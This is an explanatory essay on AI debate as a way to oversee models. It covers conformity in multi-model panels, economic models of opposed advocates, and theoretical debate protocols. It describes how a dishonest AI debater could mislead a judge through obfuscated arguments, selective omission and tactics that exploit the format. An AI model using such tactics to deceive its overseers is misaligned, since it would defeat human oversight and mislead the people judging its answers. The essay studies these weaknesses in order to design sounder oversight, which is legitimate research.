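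Their results on chain of thought are more mixed, with a single model's written reasoning helping on some questions and not on others. In mathematics, 8 of 13 judges were more accurate when they gave a one-word verdict than when they reasoned first. On general tests, 8 of 13 did better when they reasoned first. Doing so raised Qwen3 4B's score from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

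### Agreement without persuasion

Models may agree after a debate because they follow the majority, not because the better argument won. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether pieces of computer code were correct, first alone and then after reading each other's verdicts and short excerpts of each other's reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3 percent moved toward the majority the models had been shown.

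Shu then removed parts of the debate to see how much agreement remained:

| What the judges saw before answering again | Share of the rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

Most of the agreement would have come about if Shu had simply asked the judges again. Conformity also contributed, because when the judges saw random verdicts, about nine in ten of their changes followed the random majority. Adding reasons to the verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points, and some of that may come from the longer prompt.

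These figures describe the easier cases. Shu started with 600 pieces of code but could follow only 291 through every round, because some judges gave answers that the program couldn't parse. This happened more often when the judges disagreed.

Before the debate, about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions had at least one dissenter, which would have given a user reason to look more closely. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so that warning was gone. A system that runs a peer debate should therefore save the first, independent votes. If seven models split 4 to 3 on marijuana and then all vote "yes" after debating, the first vote is probably more informative.

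### When discussion can beat a vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that discussion beats a majority vote under certain conditions. In their model, each agent reasons from an underlying interpretation of the question, called a "concept", and one concept is the true one. After reading its peers' responses, an agent updates its belief about which concept is true, based on how likely each response would be under each concept.

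This lets one good response outweigh two bad ones. Suppose an agent starts undecided between the true concept and a false one. One peer's response is nine times as likely under the true concept, and two others are each twice as likely under the false one. The odds are then 9 to (2 × 2), or 9 to 4, in favor of the true concept, although the majority is wrong. An agent that only counted how many peers gave each answer, as in Choi and colleagues' model, would move toward the false concept.

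The proof assumes that the true concept leads to right answers more often than any other concept, that it fits the question best, and that no agent rules it out in advance. It also assumes that the agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one of the first responses points to the true concept more strongly than to any other. Hu, Tan and colleagues admit that independence may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases, and the experiments above suggest that both are common. One good response isn't always enough. If three peers each gave a response that was three times as likely under the false concept, the odds would be 27 to 9 against the truth.

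Still, in their own experiments with model judges, debate was more accurate than majority voting. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories are compatible, because discussion neither helps nor hurts when similar agents exchange similar answers, but helps when one of them contributes an informative response. On this view, the disagreement is about how often that happens and whether the models can recognize a good response.

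Several researchers have tried to make it arise more often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change the start of the debate and the way the models listen. They sample more answers than they need and keep a set with as many different answers as possible, so that the right one is more likely to be present. They also train the model to state its confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. With the stated confidence rescaled to a number w between 0 and 1, the reward for honest confidence is proportional to

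z × log(w) + (1 − z) × log(1 − w)

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before scaling, a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9 costs 2.30, compared with 0.92 at a confidence of 0.6, so bluffing is expensive. On six benchmarks, their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting.

The proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to succeed. That is plausible for a hard problem with many possible answers, but choosing starting answers for variety also gives rare mistakes more weight than they had in the original sample. The confidence training needs an answer key, and there is no key for how confident a model should be that marijuana ought to be legal.

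Nguyen and colleagues' method needs no training. Before each round, another model selects the answers that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and passes them to the agents unchanged. The agents also see the last vote and a measure of how uncertain each answer is. The full method beat majority voting for all four models tested, by 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points on average. It also did better on average than showing the agents only the vote or only the uncertainty, which suggests that the selection of messages matters. Their results are also more favorable to ordinary debate than Choi and colleagues' are. Ordinary debate beat majority voting for two of the four models, though by only a third of a percentage point for Llama 3.1 8B.

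Both methods protect minority answers. A yes/no question has only two answers, so keeping both under consideration is close to assigning the sides in advance.

### Assigned sides and a separate judge

The martingale result doesn't apply to a debate between Alice and Bob before a judge, because they keep their assigned sides and the judge's belief isn't an average of theirs. For the same reason, there's no danger of the debaters conforming to each other.

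Shared mistakes, like the one about Portugal, do carry over, and a judge that is the same model would probably miss them too. The alternatives that use less compute also carry over. A judge who reads a debate uses more tokens than one who answers directly, so a fair test would also let the judge use the same number of tokens to vote over several answers or revise its own.

Adding a judge can make a large difference. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once on questions about cultural norms, and a third model gave the final answer. That answer was more accurate than self-correction in 20 of 21 settings. Before the judge answered, both debaters were more accurate than self-correction in only 9 of them. But the judge was a larger model, so some of the gain may come from its greater ability to assess the answers.

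*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared debate with assigned sides to the alternatives. The models had to find errors in answers written by GPT-4. The scores below are averages over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. The ranges show how the scores varied when GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B swapped roles, including judge where there was one.

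| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 77.3 |
| Peer debate that seeks consensus | 82.1 to 82.4 |
| Assigned sides before a judge | 62.1 to 71.0 |
| Collaborative debate before a judge | 83.1 to 83.5 |

Debaters who were assigned sides misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and the judge missed errors that either model would have caught alone. In the collaborative version, the debaters still argued for different answers, but they were prompted to concede correct points, and a program checked their quotations against the source. This version also beat repeated voting in a separate comparison with matched budgets.

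Chen and colleagues explain the failure with game theory. Debaters face no penalty for what they say, and each tries to win regardless of the truth. One possible equilibrium is "babbling", in which the judge ignores the debaters because their messages carry no information, and the debaters have no reason to be informative because the judge ignores them. Competition alone can't rule this out. But their proof that competitive debate ranks last assumes its worst equilibrium and the best equilibrium for the other two procedures. It therefore shows only that competition doesn't guarantee informative debate, which is a much weaker claim than that collaboration is better. They acknowledge that other experiments found competitive debate informative. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, it helped judges more than consultancy did.

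The set-up also put debate with assigned sides at a disadvantage. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters and had no obvious need for their help. The models debated even when they had independently given the same answer, which forced one of them to argue against it. Skipping those cases improved the scores, but they stayed below those of the collaborative version.

The vote on marijuana was 8 to 2, but it might have been 10 to 0. In that case, neither a vote nor a discussion among the ten would have included a case against legalization. A debate with assigned sides would still include one, because Bob has to argue against legalization.

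## Why might two opposed advocates bring out more evidence than one?

Giving Bob the case against legalization guarantees that someone makes that case, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything from it. The argument that the judge will learn something has four premises:

1. The debaters know the important evidence or can find it.
2. Each debater presents whatever helps its own side. With two opposed sides, every important piece of evidence then has someone who wants to show it.
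3. False evidence doesn't survive, because either the judge or the opponent exposes it.
4. The judge can weigh the evidence that comes out.

If all four premises hold, a judge who hears both sides should usually get closer to the answer the full evidence supports than a judge who hears only one. The 2018 proposal for AI debate is mostly about the third premise. Economists had been working on the second since the 1980s.

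### The 2018 game and the hidden digit

In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory but say that only experiments can show whether it is true in a given setting.

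Irving and colleagues tried debate informally with people. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. They can say what they like, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more claims about the picture, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play.

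The formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits and no language. The researchers trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognize a digit from four or six random pixels of the pen stroke. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the program arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

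| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed to one digit | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the best-known result. It somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge only had to choose between the two claimed digits, while without debate it chose among all ten. On the other hand, an image counted as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies. In the middle column, the judge considered all ten digits even with debate, and the liar won if the judge made any mistake. Debate still helped there, but by 11.5 and 15 percentage points, compared with 37 and 29.5 in the last column.

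These figures compare debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by one advocate, so they don't measure how much the second advocate adds. The debaters were also search programs that could test moves on the judge itself, which makes them very different from language models arguing about drugs.

The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. The dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for example. The honest debater could have refuted this by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let debaters show only pixels with ink. A debate about a new drug could have the same problem if the best evidence for its safety is that a large trial found no side effects, but the debaters can cite only side effects that were reported.

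### Hearing one side, and hearing what it leaves out

Even an advocate who never lies can mislead a judge. Suppose the question is whether legalizing marijuana reduces violent crime, and the judge starts at even odds. Of seven independent studies of equal quality, three point to "yes" and four to "no", and each doubles the odds of the answer it supports.

If the judge hears only Alice, who cites the three studies for "yes", the odds of "yes" become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9. If Bob then cites the four studies for "no", the odds fall to 8 to 16, or 1 to 2, and the probability of "yes" falls to 1/3. Alice's statements were all true and the judge's arithmetic was correct, so the first verdict was wrong only because she left out the four studies that Bob cited.

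A shrewd judge might have noticed the omission without Bob's help. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who try to influence a decision with information that the decision-maker can verify. They found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and about what the parties want. In the example, the judge would have to know that seven studies exist, that Alice has read them all, and that she would cite every study that helped her. The judge could then infer that the four studies she left out point to "no", and reach 1/3 from her speech alone.

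In practice, Alice may not have read all seven. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use a model in which an advocate can hide evidence but not falsify it, and may also have no evidence to show. Since an advocate can't prove ignorance, the judge can't tell whether silence means "I don't know" or "I'd rather not say." If p is the chance that Alice has read a given study, her silence about it multiplies the odds of "yes" by

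(3 − 2p) / (3 − p)

This is 1/2 if she has certainly read the study, the same as if Bob had cited it. If there is a 50 percent chance that she has read it, it is only 4/5. Her silence about four studies then has these effects:

| What the judge assumes about Alice | Probability of "yes" after her speech |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the judge ignores her silence) | 89% |
| 50% chance that she has read each study | 77% |
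| 90% chance | 46% |
| She has read them all | 33% |

So a judge who draws inferences from silence can partly correct for hearing one side. But a person who asks a system about marijuana and crime probably doesn't know how many studies there are. With Bob in the debate, the judge doesn't need to know, because Bob has a reason to bring up the studies the other side leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for a well-informed, strategic judge. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica write that for all the information to be revealed, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Two cannabis companies wouldn't meet this condition, since both would leave out the same four studies.

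An opponent can also affect what Alice discloses. In Kartik and colleagues' model, if disclosure has no downside for her, she discloses the same evidence with or without Bob. If it does have a downside, she may hold back borderline evidence when Bob is there, because she expects his evidence to correct some of the judge's suspicion about her silence. The judge can then be worse off with two opposed advocates than with one. If concealment has a downside instead, for example because auditors may catch it, the effect reverses and each advocate discloses more because of the other. A strict turn limit may give disclosure a downside, since every study a debater mentions uses up space. A judge who penalizes debaters for hiding evidence would encourage them to disclose more.

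All of these results depend on evidence that nobody can fake. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) examines what happens if two fully informed advocates with opposed interests can misreport the facts. The judge learns nothing from them if lying carries no penalty, and everything if lying is impossible. If bigger lies carry bigger penalties, the advocates sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, so the judge learns only some of the facts. In the Primer's recipe, Alice is penalized for a false claim like the one about Portugal only if Bob catches it and the judge cares. Requiring quotations from sources that the judge can open would bring the debate closer to the economists' assumption that evidence can't be faked.

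### Why advocates might search harder

Alice and Bob already had their studies in that example. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a reason why opposed advocates might also find more evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the reasoning with a model of a decision-maker who hires people to look for evidence for and against a policy change.

The decision-maker can pay investigators only according to the final decision. The policy changes if all the evidence found favors one direction, but evidence on both sides cancels out and the old policy stays, as it would if nobody had found anything. A lone investigator who gets a bonus for a change therefore has no reason to keep looking after finding evidence for one side, because evidence for the other would cost them the bonus.

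Suppose each search has a 50 percent chance of finding evidence. An investigator who searches one side has a 50 percent chance of changing the decision. Searching both sides also gives a 50 percent chance of ending up with evidence on exactly one side, so a bonus for changing the decision, however large, gives the investigator no reason to commit to both searches. Now suppose there are two advocates, each paid a bonus only if the decision goes their way. If both search, each has a 25 percent chance of winning by finding evidence when the other finds none. An advocate who doesn't search never wins, so a bonus of just over four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search.

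The argument assumes that the decision-maker reads the evidence correctly and that nobody can forge it. It also assumes that advocates would rather avoid the effort of searching. It therefore doesn't explain much about the Primer's debaters, who receive no reward. It fits better when developers train debaters to win.

Beniers and colleagues add that an advocate may give up once the other has found good evidence, because the best remaining outcome is a draw. To keep both searching, the decision-maker has to reward a draw as well, which a judge who only names a winner does not do. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic, describes a set-up in which the reward depends on the judge's confidence. A debater on the weaker side still gains by lowering the judge's confidence in the other answer from 90 to 70 percent.

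### When there is time for only two arguments

With enough time, the judge could hear all seven studies. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask what a listener should do when there isn't enough time. In their model, five equally important facts each favor one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts, can't lie, and can cite only facts in their own favor. The listener hears just two facts before deciding.

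Five facts can fall in 32 different ways. The table shows how many of these lead to a wrong verdict.

| Who speaks | How the listener decides | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater cites two facts | Any two are enough | 10 |
| One debater cites two facts | Both must come from facts 1 to 3, or both from facts 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both cite one fact at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
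| One cites a fact, then the other replies | Best possible rule | 3 |

Two opposed speakers do best, but only when one replies to the other. If they speak at the same time, they do slightly worse than a single speaker with a clever listener. The biggest improvement in the table, from ten errors to four, comes from a better way of listening to a single speaker.

Under the best rule for replies, only some replies count. If the first debater cites fact 1, for example, the second wins only by citing fact 2. Citing fact 3 amounts to admitting that fact 2 favors the opponent. People seem to judge replies similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student can reply with equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or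 Brussels. Half chose Manila, presumably because any other reply would make the audience wonder whether education had also got worse elsewhere in Asia.

The best rule is too arbitrary for anyone to use in a real debate. A simpler rule requires the second debater to answer a Far East city with another Far East city, and any other city with one from outside the region. This rule leads to seven errors, compared with four when there is only one speaker.

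Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that makes no errors. The first debater claims that three facts favor their side, and the second wins by showing that one of them doesn't. A debater who has three such facts can name them safely, but one who has fewer must make a false claim, which the opponent can expose. The listener has to check only one fact. Irving and colleagues hope for this situation, in which refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The procedure also suggests that debaters should attack each other's claims, because Alice and Bob lose this advantage if they just take turns adding points.

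### What happens when people argue the other side

The judges in these models never misread the evidence they get. Real people do, and psychologists have tested whether opposition helps them.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by using materials that made it more obvious, reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found something similar for anchoring, in which people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen. The number influenced experts less when they listed reasons why it might be wrong.

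These results support showing the judge the other side's case. They are weaker evidence for adding a second advocate, because the participants had no opponent and were instructed to consider the other side themselves. A single model could follow the same instruction in one call.

It doesn't seem to be enough for someone to play the opponent, either. Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred choice regardless of their own opinion. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with sincere disagreement. Sincere dissenters led to more and better solutions than three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion didn't, and one whose opinion nobody knew. An earlier study suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompts people to bolster the view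 they already hold.

Someone who sincerely disagrees apparently makes people rethink an issue more than someone assigned to disagree, even when both give the same arguments. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favored low compensation in a legal case and read messages that supposedly came from other people. In some conditions, one of these people argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to, and the arguments were identical. In an interview with Ilaria Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth attributes the difference to the jolt that real disagreement gives people. She considers an artificial method used at the investment firm Finchwood Capital nearly as good. After choosing a stock, the staff spend several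 days writing a case against buying it and then have to defend that case under questioning.

How a group organizes its dissent may matter too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used devil's advocacy (criticizing a plan) and others used dialectical inquiry (countering it with a rival plan). Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. This small study is weak evidence that a second debater might be more useful as a critic than as the advocate of a rival answer.

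Nemeth's results are a reason for caution about Alice and Bob's debate, but they don't refute the approach. Her participants belonged to a group and already had a view to defend, while the judge of a debate ideally starts without one. Her finding that sincere dissent works better than role-play also doesn't show that role-play is worse than no dissent. Still, both of the Primer's debaters are playing a role, and a model might also argue less persuasively for an answer it wouldn't choose itself. In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Bowman nevertheless defends assigning sides, arguing that we can't assume a model prefers the side it could best support with evidence. He compares the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

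### Where the argument breaks down

Debate can't bring out evidence that neither side has, a risk whenever one model plays every part without access to sources. Using models from different companies may not help much, because their training data overlap. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI decisions easier to audit, therefore gives agreement between such models little weight unless the debate turned up new evidence that passed an audit. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), many experiments have tested debate where the judge lacks decisive evidence, such as a hidden text that only the debaters can read.

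Even when debate brings out the evidence, the judge may not be able to weigh it. If Alice's three studies all analyze the same survey, they should count as roughly one, and the odds are nearer 2 to 1 than 8 to 1. If the studies are independent and Bob refutes one, the odds are still 4 to 1 in her favor, but a judge may feel that she has lost. This is a risk under Irving and colleagues' rules, which let a debater win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. For cases that rest on several pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence ("three studies for, four against") and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the judge can combine the evidence by simple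 addition, as with the seven studies, but are less sure about harder cases. Bowman concedes that his version of debate doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for the judge.

The format itself can also mislead. Suppose a judge starts at 50 percent, each study doubles the odds of the answer it supports, and nine of ten studies point to "yes". All ten studies together give odds of 256 to 1, a probability above 99 percent. If each debater has time to cite only one study, the judge stays at 50 percent. If each has time for three, Alice cites three for "yes" and Bob cites the only one for "no", which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Two speeches of equal length can therefore make a nearly settled question look open, especially when the speeches are short.

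A judge could correct for this by noticing when one side runs out of evidence. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study rules for picking the winner when the true facts limit what each side can argue. In one of their examples, a politician sets up a game between two economists that reveals roughly how many supporting examples each had to choose from. A shortage of evidence is harder to notice when the debaters are language models, because they rarely run out of things to say. A model with only one study to cite can fill four turns with vaguer points, much as Bob ended the drug debate by predicting "new problems" that he didn't name. It would help to have the judge list the separate pieces of evidence on each side before reaching a verdict, and to let a debater with more evidence keep going.

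## Can a judge reach the right verdict without checking every step?

A judge can list the evidence on each side when there are seven studies, but nobody could check seven hundred, each with its own data, methods and arithmetic. The 2018 proposal addresses this by having the debaters narrow their disagreement until what remains is small enough for the judge to check.

### Narrowing a dispute

In the vacation debate, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, and the judge doesn't have to compare the two destinations in detail. Irving and colleagues explain that the full reason for a verdict is a huge tree of arguments and possible replies, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters always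 make their best move, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

For a more exact example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. In each round, Alice has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong.

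| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The two halves have to add up to Alice's total, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The judge only has to check the addition and, at the end, whether 15 is prime. It takes four rounds to get from 16 numbers to one, and only 20 to get from a million to one. However, Bob has to know in each round which half is wrong.

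### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues measured the power of this method with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. For example, a program can easily check that an exam timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may be hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a board game with a turn limit if both sides played perfectly. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

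To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H. If a single AI gives an answer with supporting reasons and H checks them directly, the method covers problems in NP. With a debate of polynomial length and perfect play, it covers everything in PSPACE. The proof is short, because every problem in PSPACE can take this form, where q is the question and each x is a statement in the debate:

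∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice has a winning strategy if she can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until H accepts her case.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, so a given human may not be one. It also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so that Bob can always find the lie. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only".

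A polynomial-time judge might still have a lot to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore counted how many bits (ones and zeros) the judge has to look at, which they call debate query complexity. In their method, the debaters first hold the debate, and then Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to decide it. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. If the calculation has m steps, the judge has to read at most

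log₂ m + 3

bits. That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion, so the judge's work grows very slowly. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20, which is the minimum if every bit of the input matters. These are bits of a formal transcript, so a human judge shouldn't expect to decide a debate about drugs after reading 20 words. This result also assumes unlimited debaters.

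### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate ran into trouble as soon as researchers tried it on hard questions, because real debaters have limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The researchers found ways to block several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate.

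In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater gives a long case for a wrong answer. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps contains the error. The researchers who described the problem found no remedy for it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with the sub-claims that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob can run a quick test that proves factors exist but doesn't reveal them. If he could reliably tell which sub-claim was false, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, which is too hard for either debater. The debate has the same structure as the prime-counting one, except that Bob no longer knows which half to dispute.

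Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example, because testing whether a number is prime is known to be far easier than factoring it. The physics arguments had no such clue. To build such an argument, a dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is substantial enough to support the debater's answer, probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

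A judge can't safely distrust all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics, they had about 30 steps before they were half finished, and the judge often needed to be 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. An honest Bob can only say that each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a judge who checks five steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding the error. If all 100 steps were right, a dishonest Bob could say the same thing, and the judge's five checks would usually give the same result in both cases.

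Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument therefore has to be short, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a method that keeps arguments short enough for the debaters to handle. One debater, Alice, has to write out every step. The other, Bob, points to one that he disputes, and the judge checks only that one. Bob can examine each step, so Alice can't use a summary to hide a flaw. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

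Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, discard those with clear flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Alice carries out the plan and documents every decision. When she discards a study, she also estimates how likely a person would be to agree that it is flawed, say 75 percent. If Bob objects to that decision, human raters judge whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if close to 75 percent of them say it is, and Bob wins otherwise.

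This requires that small changes in people's opinions don't change the outcome much. If a shift of one percentage point in the raters' answers can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of human judgments grows with K², regardless of the argument's length. Even with K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because the judge has to measure the raters' opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. These numbers are meant to make the proof work, and a practical version would need a much rougher test.

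A more basic limitation is that Alice may be unable to write out her full argument. Her own reasoning may be short because it relies on concepts the judge doesn't have, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version a human could follow might be far too long to produce. The debaters would then have to split that version into parts and explore only some of them, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano had already noticed something similar about human experts, who can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check.

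### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first released in 2025, that no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the "prover", splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the "estimator", gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and the rewards depend on how wrong Bob was and whether Alice got the direction right.

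Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90 percent. If Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So it doesn't help Alice to make an argument with a hidden flaw that she can't find herself. The full protocol has several rounds and also rewards Alice for catching Bob in an inconsistency, but the principle is the same.

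The drawback is that honest arguments can fail too. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, and Alice's conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one is false, say he doesn't know which, and again give each a probability of 90 percent. Each estimate is off by only ten points, but Bob's claim that one is false implies that the conclusion is certainly false.

For this reason, Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is small. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be right has a ρ of 10. Bob can beat a false argument whether it is stable or not, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. For claims that need long chains of exact steps, such as mathematical theorems,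 Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead.

Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong on a particular one. The known bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

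### A majority of 99 papers

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either object that the argument is too fragile or pick a sub-claim at random to debate next.

In the main example, an AI has written a social science paper, and the pro/con question is whether the literature justifies one of the paper's statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it.

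Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice claims that 66 of them (two thirds) support the assumption. If a majority doesn't support it, at most 49 papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are wrong, and have at least a 17/66 chance (about 26 percent) of picking a wrong one. As the number of papers grows, this minimum approaches one in four.

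If Alice claims only 50 papers, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority. A single random check has a 2 percent chance of finding it, and Bob must check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | False ones if there is no majority | Chance that one check finds a false one | Chance with ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 55 | at least 6 | 11% | 68% |
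| 60 | at least 11 | 18% | 87% |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% | 95% |
| 80 | at least 31 | 39% | 99% |

Li and colleagues measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity, which they also write as ρ because it is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability. If the conclusion is wrong and Bob samples as well as possible, his chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. ρ is just under 4 for Alice's 66 papers and 50 for her 50 papers. The rules set a maximum ρ in advance, and Alice loses if her argument exceeds it.

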